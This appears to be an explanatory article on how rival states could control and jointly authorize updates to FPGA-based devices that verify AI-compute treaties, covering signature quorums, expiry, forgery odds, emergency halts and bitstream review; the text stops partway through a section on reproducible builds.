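# Who may reconfigure a treaty verification FPGA, and how states jointly authorize updates

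## What a treaty FPGA does and why control of its configuration matters

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that leaves the factory without a fixed function. Whoever installs it sets its function by loading a file, called the bitstream, that configures the chip's logic circuits and the wiring between them. Loading a different bitstream changes what the chip does. Telecoms firms, stock exchanges and armed forces use FPGAs for work that is too fast for ordinary software and too specialised to justify a custom chip.

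Researchers who study how states might verify an agreement on AI are also interested in FPGAs. If two rival states accept limits on how they train or deploy AI systems, each will want evidence from inside the other's data centres. A treaty device is an FPGA-based module that produces this evidence. The prover is the state, together with its companies, whose data centre contains the device. The verifier is the state or body that relies on the device's output. AI hardware changes quickly, and the rules about it probably will too, so the parties will want to be able to change the device, ideally without sending engineers to replace it. But if they can change it, somebody may also be able to change it in secret.

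### The chip and its bitstream

Much of an FPGA consists of lookup tables, small memories that each store the output of a logic function for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs holds four bits. If those bits are 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 respectively, the table behaves as an OR gate. Changing the last bit to 0 makes it an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 0 instead of 1 when both inputs are 1. The tables sit among storage elements, arithmetic units, input and output circuits, and a dense grid of wires with switches at the crossings.

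The bitstream holds the contents of each table, the position of each switch, the electrical behaviour of the pins and the starting contents of the memories. It also carries commands for the chip's loading circuit, an identifier for the chip model and a checksum to detect transmission errors. In a mid-range FPGA with half a million six-input tables, the tables alone take about 32 million bits and the wiring takes many more, so nobody checks the file by eye.

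FPGAs differ in where they keep the configuration.

- SRAM types, which include nearly all the large and fast ones, keep it in memory cells that go blank when the power goes off. At every start the chip has to fetch its bitstream again, usually from a separate memory chip on the same board or from a nearby processor.
- Flash types keep it in cells on the chip that survive a power cut. They start almost at once and need no outside file to do so, though anyone with the right access can still erase and rewrite them.
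- One-time-programmable types form permanent connections when someone first programs them. Nobody can reprogram them afterwards, whether to fix a fault or to plant one.

A tap on a fast data-centre link will probably need an SRAM-based FPGA, which loads its design from a memory chip every time it boots. An attacker can substitute another design during loading by swapping the memory chip or interfering with the wires between it and the FPGA. The operator of a data centre can force a reload at any time by arranging a power cut. The defence is a check at boot, which relies on two pieces of cryptography.

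### Hashes and signatures

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint, called a digest, from data of any length. The same input always gives the same digest. With a good cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly recover the input from its digest or find two inputs with the same digest.

The last property matters most when one side has a motive to cheat. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a lab notebook from Amodo Design, an engineering company that benchmarks hashing hardware for AI verification, gives an example with CRC32. This common checksum catches accidental errors but offers no protection against deliberate changes. In the example, one message transfers 1,000 to Alice and another transfers 9,000. Adjusting a few padding characters gives both messages the same checksum, so a verifier who holds only the checksum cannot tell which one went through.

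Digests must also be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to produce the same one by accident. A link running at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can carry up to 595 million minimum-size packets each second. With N possible digests, the first accidental collision comes after about √(πN/2) hashes on average. At the link's maximum packet rate, that takes about nine seconds (5.4 billion hashes) for 64-bit digests and about 1,200 years for 128-bit digests. Amodo Design therefore uses 128 bits as its minimum.

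A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over the hash of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. A valid signature proves who approved the file, but it doesn't prove that the file is harmless. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how consumer devices already accept new firmware only if it carries a signature made with the manufacturer's private key. A treaty device would need several states to fill the manufacturer's role.

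### Two proposed devices

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a network tap for the links between an AI data centre and the outside world. Incoming traffic first reaches a gateway that decrypts it, then passes through the tap to the internal network. Outgoing traffic takes the same path in reverse.

Inside the tap, a component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet header where the data centre's operator could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding. Where the new values must be random, the prover and verifier generate them jointly, so neither controls them. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry information. A second component hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier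 over a dedicated fibre.

An optical splitter on that fibre gives the prover an identical copy of what is sent. The prover still has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else went out. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and compares the result. A prover that ran an undeclared computation could not reproduce the traffic and would have to explain it.

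Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs because engineers can adapt them after manufacture, and because an attacker in the supply chain cannot easily sabotage a circuit design that does not yet exist when the chip leaves the factory. They estimate that one circuit for the SHA-3 hash function handles about 34 Gb/s, and that twelve handle 410 Gb/s while occupying roughly 13% of a chip that costs $4,000 or less. That is more than the roughly 320 Gb/s that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving AI models to customers would send out under their deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The design has not been built, although its individual components have precedents. Amodo Design has benchmarked ordinary processors and programmable network cards for the hashing and has left the FPGA version for later.

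The other proposal, FlexHEG, would place hardware deeper inside the data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, or each small group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would sit between the chip and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. It could then sign a claim such as "this model took less than X operations to train" without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

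Petrie and Aarne list FPGAs as one way to make the guarantee processor trustworthy, though it need not be an FPGA. Outsiders can audit the configuration, and the chip's regular structure may make physical inspection easier. Builders can also load differently arranged versions of the same logic, which makes many kinds of factory sabotage impractical.

In a hypothetical case, rival states P and Q have 1,200 network-tap devices in their data centres. Each state is the prover for the devices on its own soil and a verifier for those in the other state. Five parties, P, Q, R, S and T, are approvers, whose signatures count towards authorizing a change. A full change of configuration needs signatures from P, Q and two of the other three. Changing a parameter or extending the current version's life needs signatures from any three of the five.

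### What the parties would want to change

Faster links are the most predictable reason for an update. Amodo Design puts current rack-to-rack links in frontier AI data centres at 100 to 800 Gb/s, with 1.6 Tb/s arriving during 2026. Scaling up the SHA-3 estimate gives 24 hashing circuits and about a quarter of the same chip for 800 Gb/s, and about half the chip for 1.6 Tb/s. The logic would therefore fit, but the board might lack the optical transceivers for the faster links, and a bitstream can't add them.

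The hashing scheme could also need replacing for reasons other than speed. The two algorithms that did best in Amodo Design's tests on realistic traffic, SipHash and AES-GMAC, both use a secret key. If only the verifier knows the key, the prover cannot recompute the hashes, so it cannot confirm that the tap sends out nothing else. If the prover also knows the key, AES-GMAC no longer prevents it from constructing two different inputs with the same digest. Parties that first chose a keyed hash for its speed might well want to switch to an unkeyed one such as SHA-3. They might also change whether they hash entire packets, only packet contents, or reassembled data streams, a choice Amodo Design treats as open.

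Bugs are another reason to update the configuration. If the warden fails to randomize port numbers for one class of connection, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an outside client choosing between two port numbers, at 1,000 requests per second, can pass about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre. A data centre that opens its own connections can encode nearly 15 bits in the port number of each one. The parties would want to fix such a bug within days of finding it.

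Finally, P and Q might agree to report a new quantity. In the second year of the treaty, they could decide that each data centre should declare how much of its computing goes to training new models and how much to running existing ones, a figure nobody had thought to ask for when the devices were installed.

### What a hostile configuration could do

A cheating prover would want to blind the device rather than switch it off, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, observes that the prover would also have to make the verifier's hardware forge plausible output. A substituted bitstream could do this. It might let packets with a private mark pass unrecorded and hash all other traffic correctly, so that every hash the verifier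 later challenged would check out.

The verifier may be tempted to use the device for spying, since a tap handles the prover's traffic in readable form, including customer data and possibly the AI models themselves. The tap design offers some protection against this whatever the bitstream does. If the device sent out anything other than correct hashes, the prover would find the discrepancy when it recomputed them. Cankaya concludes that even a fully successful attack on the taps would not defeat the system. However, a device can still leak one bit each time it produces a deliberate "fault", so the parties would need to agree on a tolerable fault rate.

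That confidence holds only if the hashes reveal nothing, which depends on how many packets each hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues consider the case in which each hash covers one packet and each packet carries one token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. A model has around 200,000 possible tokens. If the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up each hash to read the model's output. Unpredictable details such as timestamps would prevent this attack, as would covering 100 packets with each hash. But an engineer would probably classify the number of packets per hash as a parameter, and in the example any three approvers can change a parameter over P's objection.

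The verifier depends on the configuration more than the prover does. The prover can check the tap's output at any time, but the verifier cannot see the input, because the arrangement exists to keep the plaintext from the verifier. The verifier can install several processors from different suppliers and compare their results, which helps against a flaw in one of them but much less against a bad design that all of them load.

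A guarantee processor exposes the prover to more risk because it has access to a chip's internal data as well as its traffic, and a hostile update could stop the chip altogether. In his talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (Davidad), who devised the original concept, requires that no future firmware update can enable covert surveillance of the owner. The device's core functions should work over a one-way link that lets new rules in but no data out, so a malicious update would have no way to send out stolen data. This is less help for a treaty device, which has to send reports.

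### Fixed logic or updatable rules

Cankaya would keep the tap's logic minimal and non-programmable. The tap would handle only the outer layers of each packet, never interpret the contents, and run no software. Because all the prover's secrets pass through it, Cankaya argues, it needs almost no attack surface, easily verified behaviour and a tightly controlled output, and only a very simple device offers all three. The programmable part would be an evaluation environment, a small air-gapped set of computers inside the prover's facility. At least three separately sourced machines, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would examine random samples of the recorded traffic and release a result only if they agree. When the rules change, the parties would write new screening software. They could also run it on old records, so anyone cheating would have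 to anticipate tests that do not exist yet. Cankaya asks readers to suppose that the United States, China and other jurisdictions wanted such a treaty.

FlexHEG is motivated by the concern that fixed rules become outdated. Petrie and colleagues want governance to adapt without a new treaty for each new problem. They suggest that guarantee processors could be required to install a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and to block the chip if they haven't. Davidad asks for policies that authorities can update "every 10 minutes maybe", fast enough to respond to an AI emergency. Some updates should also irreversibly limit later ones, so that the parties can commit never to restrict certain things.

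Some of this disagreement comes from the devices having different jobs. A processor that blocks forbidden work needs the current rule when it decides what to block. A tap only records, so the judgement can happen elsewhere, weeks later. The ten-minute figure is also for policies, which are rules that existing logic on the device reads and applies. Rival states probably could not review and sign a new FPGA design that quickly.

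Of the four changes, the new quantity to report suits the fixed tap best. If the parties can calculate the quantity from recorded traffic, they need only new evaluation software, which can also cover the months before they agreed to request it. An updated device could start counting only from the day of the update. The fixed tap fails if the relevant data never crossed the tapped link, as with much of the data chips exchange during training. A guarantee processor with new firmware would be better placed to measure that data.

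Updatable logic has the advantage for the hashing scheme and the port-number bug. Evaluation software can't strengthen a weak hash after the fact or find messages that escaped in port numbers, since the hashes cover packet contents but not headers. With truly fixed taps, P and Q would have to replace hardware at 1,200 points and inspect every replacement. Simple logic has fewer bugs and so needs fewer updates, which seems right for the hashing part. But the warden has to track the state of every open connection and adjust sequence numbers in both directions, which Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge could become complicated. Cankaya also notes that nobody has yet built a warden hardwired into an FPGA, and a first version will need corrections. Faster links favour updatable logic only slightly, because they often require new optical hardware anyway.

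Cankaya uses "non-programmable" for logic that runs no software, and expects the taps to be FPGAs. But if they are SRAM-based FPGAs, they load a bitstream at every boot, and someone decides which one. Even under a ban on updates, someone would still have to make that decision, though less often.

A mixed arrangement is probably more workable. The capture logic stays small, seldom changes, and needs the treaty's strictest approval to change, while rules that change often go in evaluation software or in parameters with agreed limits. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar gradation for FlexHEG, with a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for parameter changes within a specified range. The two classes of change in the P and Q example follow the same pattern, though the packets-per-hash setting shows how much the required approval depends on what the parties agree to call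 a parameter.

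## Deciding who may approve a change

States could divide control over a treaty device in four ways. They could forbid all changes, let each state control its own hardware and check what the other side's hardware produces, require every approver to sign each change, or require signatures from only a fixed number of approvers. No states have adopted any of these arrangements for AI, so the evidence consists of design papers and arithmetic.

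### Who has to trust whom

A ban on changes makes both sides depend on a single decision. P and Q must each believe that their engineers found every serious flaw before installation and that nobody can replace the stored bitstream afterwards. They do not have to trust later votes by each other or by any third state. If somebody finds a flaw after installation, the parties must either replace hardware at 1,200 points or accept the flaw, and whoever finds it first may prefer not to disclose it.

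Cankaya proposes that each state trust only electronics made and assembled domestically. In the gateway Cankaya and colleagues describe, the verifier relies on its own hash processor, and the prover recomputes that processor's output. The prover controls a separate unit that re-times the outgoing hashes, and an optical splitter lets the verifier confirm that this unit passed them on unaltered. To produce the joint random numbers for packet headers, each side's generator commits to a value before receiving the other's. Both sides then reveal their values, and the device combines them. Both sides still have to trust the building's physical security and the gateway's optical splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

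Under this arrangement, Q could reprogram its own hash processor inside P's data centre without P's signature. But if the new version produced different hashes, P could not reproduce them and would report a fault. Q could therefore fix a bug on its own if the fix did not change the hashes, but it would still need P's agreement to use a new hash function.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the FlexHEG series, consider a stricter version for guarantee processors. Two rival blocs each supply a chip built to the same specification, all data passes through both chips, and the device locks if their outputs differ. If one bloc installed an update that changed its chip's output, the device would stay locked until the other bloc installed a matching update, so in practice both blocs would have to consent.

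A mismatch also doesn't reveal its cause. Cankaya notes that a hash can fail to verify because of covert cheating, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. If each side updated its hardware whenever it liked, investigators would also have to rule out those updates as the cause.

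Joint approval is necessary when both sides must rely on the same logic. If every approver must sign, P can block a hostile change by refusing, so for that protection it needs to trust only its own reviewers and the security of its own key. It also has to trust the other four approvers to sign when a change is needed. Under a k-of-n rule, one absent approver can no longer block every change, but P has to trust that k of the others will not combine against it.

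### Vetoes and votes

Aarne and Petrie start by requiring unanimous approval. The manufacturer loads the public keys of a small number of major states or blocs into each device during assembly, and the device accepts new firmware only if all of those states or blocs have signed it. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months. If the full group cannot agree on the next version, a smaller group, perhaps a majority, can extend the current one.

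Requiring unanimity makes it hard for any faction to use the rules for its own political ends. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Larger groups are more likely to include a very risk-tolerant approver, and they are slower. Smaller states could share one seat, which would give them a stake without adding many vetoes.

The alternative is a supermajority vote. Some states might have more votes than others, and even large companies might negotiate a vote. Aarne and Petrie worry that a controlling coalition could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, or pressure a leading AI developer to share its technology, so they expect major states to insist on a veto. A state might accept the risk of being outvoted if it valued a check on concentrated power and didn't know whether it would be the coalition's target.

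If a change needs signatures from k of n parties, blocking it takes n−k+1 refusals. A count of n−k is one too few, because it leaves k parties who can still approve the change. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it takes two refusals to block a change, since one refusal still leaves four signatures. Forging an approval takes k parties or k stolen keys.

The full-change rule in the example combines both approaches, with vetoes for P and Q and a vote among R, S and T. It is equivalent to a weighted vote in which P and Q have two votes each, the others have one each, and a change needs six of the seven. Blocking takes 7−6+1 = 2 votes, so either P or Q can block a change alone, and any two of R, S and T can block it together. The n−k formula would give one vote, which would wrongly imply that R has a veto.

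### Expiry, extensions and double approval

Updates expire so that owners cannot ignore new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions, which are most likely to have bugs, expire after as little as a month, and that later versions last longer as the firmware stabilizes. The parties could omit expiry dates if owners proved which version they were running and other states retaliated against those that failed to update. But an owner might prove that it had installed the new version and then return to the old one. Even if the device prevented that, the owner could delay installation until everyone else had finished, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

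Installing the update in stages would limit what a party could gain by delaying. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for voluntary commitments, where the parties take turns binding subsets of their devices and so replace one large gamble with many small ones. If P and Q had 600 taps each, they could each update 50 per round over 12 rounds, and either could stop if the other fell behind.

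Expiry creates a new source of leverage, because all the devices lock if the approvers cannot agree. In the worst case Aarne and Petrie consider, an approver has found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anything further, which would shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Allowing the current version to be extended with fewer signatures removes most of that leverage.

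If a single signature is enough for an extension, however, one approver can cheat. Suppose all the approvers agree on a stricter version. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the devices cannot detect that a newer version exists. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also lets a smaller group block extensions. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

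The overlap between the two groups of signers measures the protection against double approval. If k1 of n parties sign an update and k2 sign an extension, at least k1+k2−n of them must have signed both. In the example, a full change has at least four signatures and an extension at least three, so at least 4+3−5 = 2 parties signed both. If T stayed out of the update, P would need one accomplice among Q, R and S, plus T's signature on the extension, which T might give innocently.

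| Signatures needed for an extension | Double signers needed to keep the old version alive beside an update with four signatures | Refusals needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to five. Each extra signature required for an extension means that secret double approval takes one more party and hostage-taking takes one fewer, so no number of signatures makes both harder. Requiring three signatures looks like a reasonable compromise for a tap, because a wrongful lapse could cut off a data centre, while a wrongful extension leaves a record that honest parties may later find.

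Two versions can also be valid at the same time without any cheating. If three approvers extend the old version by 90 days and the full group approves a new one on day 30, both are valid for the next 60 days. The update could set an end date for the old version, but a device that never receives the update cannot act on that date. Rollback protection also works only after the device has received the newer version. The simplest remedy is to keep extensions short. A 30-day extension would have limited the overlap to about half of those 60 days, even if the new version had been approved the day after the extension began.

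Devices could also prove which version they are running. Aarne and Petrie point out that an owner might claim some chips were lost in transit when they were really in a secret data centre. This excuse is weaker for the example's taps, which sit at 1,200 known points, because the verifier would notice if one was not reporting. Proving that an approver did not sign something is harder. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the series, think it would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key. The signing device itself might number everything it signs and block conflicting approvals, though the details remain a research problem.

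### The odds of deadlock and forgery

Suppose each approver is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of n approvers are reachable is the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n,i) × 0.95^i × 0.05^(n−i), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. The example's full-change rule requires P, Q and at least two of the other three approvers, so the probability that enough approvers are reachable is 0.95² for P and Q, multiplied by the 99.3% chance that at least two of the other three are reachable.

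The same formula gives the chance of forgery if each approver's chance of being reachable is replaced with its chance of being compromised. The table assumes that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each approver's signing process. In the last column, the attacker is P itself, which is more likely. P signs willingly, so it needs to compromise only the others.

| Rule | Enough approvers reachable | Forgery by an outsider | Forgery by P |
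|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 77.4% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 1 in 860 | 1 in 71 |
| P, Q and two of R, S and T | 89.6% | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 2,800 |

The full-change rule is a 4-of-5 rule that also requires approval from both P and Q. This extra requirement lowers availability by about eight percentage points and makes forgery only slightly harder. On these numbers alone, plain 4-of-5 would be the better choice.

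Availability matters more when a change has a deadline. A change that misses one signing session can usually wait for the next, but if an extension isn't signed in time, the devices lapse. If extensions came up four times a year, each with a single chance to sign, requiring all five signatures would avoid a lapse for a full year only 36% of the time, while requiring any three of the five would avoid one 99.5% of the time. Longer signing windows would improve both figures. Neither figure accounts for a government refusing to sign, which is probably the greater risk in a dispute between rivals.

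The forgery figures are more misleading, because they assume the approvers fail independently, and allies don't. Suppose R and S sign whatever P signs. Under 3-of-5, P can then approve anything. Under 4-of-5, P also needs a signature from Q or T, and its chance of getting one is about 1 in 10. The full-change rule requires Q's signature, which lowers the chance to 1 in 20. Unanimity requires both Q's and T's, which lowers it to 1 in 400. The vetoes justify the loss of availability only because some approvers are allies.

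Independence can also fail through shared equipment. If all five approvers bought signing hardware from one supplier, and that hardware had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that exposed every key, the chance of forgery would be at least 1% under every rule in the table. Finding a second supplier would then matter much more than choosing between 4-of-5 and 5-of-5.

Allies can also leave the talks together, and if P, R and S do so, Q and T cannot extend anything. The parties would want to choose R, S and T so that neither rival can count on two of them. If each rival has one ally and T is neutral, T decides every contested extension and parameter change. P and Q might accept this for a month's extension but be much less willing to accept it for the settings that determine what a hash reveals.

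### Matching the quorum to the change

Petrie and Aarne would set a lower quorum for parameter changes and would also allow an update to change the approval process itself, including who the approvers are and how many must sign. Such an update needs a quorum at least as strict as any other on the device. If any three approvers could edit the list, they could get around the stricter rule for full changes by removing Q and then approving a full change without it.

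The device must also be able to determine which quorum applies. It can check whether a number falls within an agreed range, but it can't distinguish an urgent security fix from sabotage when both arrive as a new bitstream. If security fixes needed a lower quorum, signers would soon label every change a security fix.

Without a numerical limit, any three approvers could lower the packets-per-hash setting until the hashes began to reveal P's data. The parties could prevent this by putting a minimum of 100 packets per hash into the logic that only a full change can replace. The device would then reject any lower value sent as a parameter, however many approvers had signed it. P would still have to trust that 100 packets is enough to protect its data, but it could test that before joining.

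### Fallbacks and promises about later rules

The approvers also have to decide what a device does when its version expires. FlexHEG suggests a baseline ruleset, a simple and fairly restrictive set of permissions that takes over when the full rules lapse. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or running models that an authority has previously approved as safe.

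A generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary, since expiry would no longer stop ordinary work. It could also make k-of-n voting more acceptable, because an outvoted state could let its devices fall back to the baseline. But a major state would probably not accept an indefinite loss of frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie consider the mechanism very hard to build in early devices. They also mention an argument for keeping the veto, which is that if frontier AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only with every major party's consent. The baseline could then protect AI services already in use while the veto applied to research chips.

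A tap needs a fallback that its owner doesn't want to use. If the fallback still contained the port-number bug, P would have a reason to let the repaired version expire. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody can patch an irrevocable fallback without the owner's cooperation. The fallback could keep hashing all the traffic but slow the link to perhaps a tenth of its normal speed. This would cost P money without depriving Q of evidence, although any flaw in the fallback logic would remain.

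States might also want a guarantee that later rules will never exceed certain limits. Davidad's original concept depended on this, but Petrie and colleagues consider it infeasible for at least the first devices. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "requirement to report to an authority", and an unchangeable bottom layer of firmware to enforce the limits. Even then, the states with power over the rules might decline to limit that power.

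A ratchet, which lets rules become only more permissive, would be easier. It follows almost automatically if owners may decline updates, because they will accept only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine states using a ratchet after a serious AI incident, first banning all large computations on new devices and then adding exceptions as they learned which were safe. The drawbacks are that nobody could force owners to install a security fix, and that better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous too.

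A ratchet transfers poorly to a tap. A guarantee processor that blocks less gives its owner more freedom, so "more permissive" has a clear meaning. But a tap that records less helps a prover cheat, and one that reveals more helps a verifier spy. Neither direction is safe for both sides, so a ratchet would permanently favour one of them.

### Stopping a device in an emergency

In an emergency on a tap, P might have discovered a leak of its secrets, or Q might have discovered traffic that the tap fails to record. Either side would want a fix within days, but the full-change rule gives each of them a veto, and P might be exploiting the flaw that Q wants fixed.

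The approvers could prepare for this by fully reviewing and signing a few stricter configurations in advance and allowing any three of the five to activate one. For the port-number bug, a reserve configuration might block connections that the data centre opens itself, since those could carry data out. P would lose some functions for a few weeks while everyone reviewed a proper repair. This works only for problems that somebody anticipated, at least in outline.

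A halt needs no new bitstream. Cankaya's proposed evaluation environment gives each side a limited power of this kind, since one dissenting machine can hold back a disclosure but can't alter it. Stopping a tap has a larger effect because it also interrupts the record that later audits depend on.

A stopped tap should block all traffic on its link. If it let packets through unhashed, P could stop the tap, send out the results of a forbidden training run and start it again. If the tap blocks the link, Q receives no hashes, but any results sent over that link have to wait until the tap restarts and then pass through it. Q also can't see what the cluster is doing in the meantime, though the gateway was never meant to detect computation that stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues leave that to other measures, such as taps on the cluster's internal network.

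With that default, P could safely have the right to stop taps in its own data centres. It can cut their power anyway, and it loses a connection each time it stops one. Giving Q the same right over P's taps would let Q disconnect P's AI services from their customers during a crisis, so P would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. Q can instead declare the evidence inadequate, demand an inspection or suspend its own compliance.

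Q's switch would also be difficult to build. Petrie and colleagues observe that the owner controls what information reaches a device and can block any signal to stop. The only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it. With a three-month licence, Q might have to wait three months for its decision to take effect. Shorter licences would reduce the wait but require more frequent renewals, each needing Q's signature, which brings back the hostage problem. To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a device running, so they can shut it down only if they all agree.

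Even P's right to stop its own taps needs limits, because the timing of an interruption can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would suffer about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If the operator faked these failures and chose when each one cut off a response, each could convey up to 13 bits, or roughly a kilobit a day in total. The parties could require that a person order each halt, that the taps restart only at fixed times, and that the parties investigate when halts exceed an agreed number. Installing several taps from different suppliers on each link would also help, since P could switch off a suspect tap while the others kept recording.

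Automatic responses would be faster, but they seem years away. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses how well states could verify various kinds of AI agreement. It rates detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today, and only possibly verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### When an approver leaves

P can leave a treaty based on taps by disconnecting them, regardless of the signing rule. FlexHEG's enforced rulesets are harder to abandon because no state can rewrite them alone, although a state with its own chip industry could gradually switch to chips without the mechanism. The easier exit has an advantage, because when one side leaves a verification agreement, the other can respond at once, whereas a state still bound by an enforced ruleset may need time to free its own chips.

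Aarne and Petrie model the temptation to break the agreement. They value continued cooperation at 1, and both losing the AI race and a general catastrophe at 0. The first state to break the agreement can expect a value of U × (1−D) × W, where U is the value it places on winning, D is the probability that the renewed race ends in catastrophe, and W is its chance of winning after the head start. It has no reason to break the agreement if the product is below 1. With U at 1.5 and D at 10%, W has to stay below 74%. If U is 2 instead, the limit falls to 56%, and even a modest head start would be tempting.

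These values are guesses, and Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive than it is in the model. The model is still useful for judging an approval rule. If a rule leaves Q unsure for three months whether P has left the agreement, it gives P a longer head start and raises W.

Renewing early would shorten that uncertainty. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states renew their binding commitments some time before the old ones expire, so that a missing renewal serves as a warning. In the example, all five approvers could promise to sign each extension 30 days before it is due, even though three signatures are enough. The taps would keep running without P's signature, and Q would have a month to ask why it was missing.

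Losing the smaller approvers could do more damage to the signing rule. If S leaves, every full change needs all four remaining parties, and the chance of reaching enough parties falls from 89.6% to 81.5%. If T leaves too, no full change can ever pass, including one to replace S and T. P, Q and R could still extend the current version, but they could not fix its bugs.

Letting devices automatically drop an approver after a long silence would be risky, because P controls what reaches the taps in its own data centres and could withhold Q's signatures until the taps stopped counting Q. As a safer alternative, the treaty could name a reserve approver for each of R, S and T, with keys already in the devices, and let the remaining four parties activate the reserve together.

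P and Q could not use the same procedure for each other without weakening their vetoes, since any four parties could then expel the fifth. But if P left under the ordinary rule, it would keep its veto over every tap in Q's data centres. One compromise would let the other four replace P only for devices outside P's territory, and only after P has given formal notice that it is leaving or disconnected its own taps. A device can't verify either event, so all four would have to sign a statement that one of the events had occurred, and P would have to trust at least one of the four to refuse to sign a false statement.

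## Checking that a new bitstream does what was agreed

Before the approvers sign a new configuration, each needs its own reasons to believe that the file is safe. For the port-number bug, they might agree that "the warden replaces the port number of every connection with a jointly generated random one". Engineers then give them a file that may be hundreds of millions of bits long. Turning that sentence into the file takes several steps, and somebody could insert something harmful at any of them.

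### From specification to bitstream

Engineers write the design in a hardware description language (HDL), which describes circuits much as a program describes a calculation. A synthesis tool turns this description into a netlist, which lists the lookup tables, the storage elements and the connections between them. Another tool places each element on the chip and routes the wires, producing a physical netlist. The last step translates the physical netlist into the bitstream. The chip's manufacturer usually supplies all these tools as one package.

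| Step | What someone could insert | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A rule that sounds harmless but lets data leak | Analysts from both sides trying to exploit the rule on paper |
| HDL source | Lines that stop the hashing on a secret signal | Line-by-line review, and a record of which lines the tests ran |
| Bought-in blocks | A hidden function in a block that the buyer can't read | Refusing any block without readable source |
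| Synthesis | Extra circuits, or a missing safeguard | Comparing the netlist with the source |
| Placement and routing | A changed connection, or a path too slow to work reliably | Comparing the netlists before and after, and analysing signal timing |
| Bitstream generation | Altered table contents, or a reopened test port | Comparing the bitstream with the physical netlist, including the chip's settings |

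The later checks can't make up for a bad specification. If the agreed text allows too few packets per hash, a bitstream that implements it faithfully will pass every one of those checks.

### Reviewing the source

The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes detailed checks for FPGAs in American military systems. Its *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) covers the most critical systems and assumes an attacker with the resources of a state, which is also the right assumption for a treaty device. It requires a reviewer other than the author to read all the code, and every function must trace back to a written requirement. Reviewers also read the scripts that run the tools, because a script can swap one file for another without being noticed.

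Suppose a programmer working for P adds a few lines that stop the hashing for one second whenever a packet contains a particular 64-bit value. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls this a hidden switch and warns that performance testing will not find it. Even at the full packet rate of a 400 Gb/s link, random test packets would take nearly 1,000 years on average to trigger the switch.

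A coverage report is more likely to reveal the hidden lines, because it records which lines, branches and conditions the tests exercised and would show the hidden ones as code that never ran. The NSA wants teams to document and review everything the tests leave out. A more careful saboteur could build the trigger from ordinary counters that the tests exercise, so someone still has to understand each line. That is much easier with the minimal logic that Cankaya favours for the taps.

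A more practical obstacle is that designers often buy complex blocks, such as fast network interfaces, as encrypted code. The NSA accepts outside blocks only if reviewers can read them, and has them searched for malicious functions. The approvers would have to either persuade the supplier to show its source code to five governments or write their own interface, which would add to the code they have to review.

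### Building the same file five times

Harmless source can still produce a harmful bitstream if somebody has tampered with the tools. The five approvers test for this with a reproducible build. Each runs the same tools on the same source, using its own computers, and hashes the resulting file. If an attacker altered one approver's tools, that approver's hash would probably differ from the other four.

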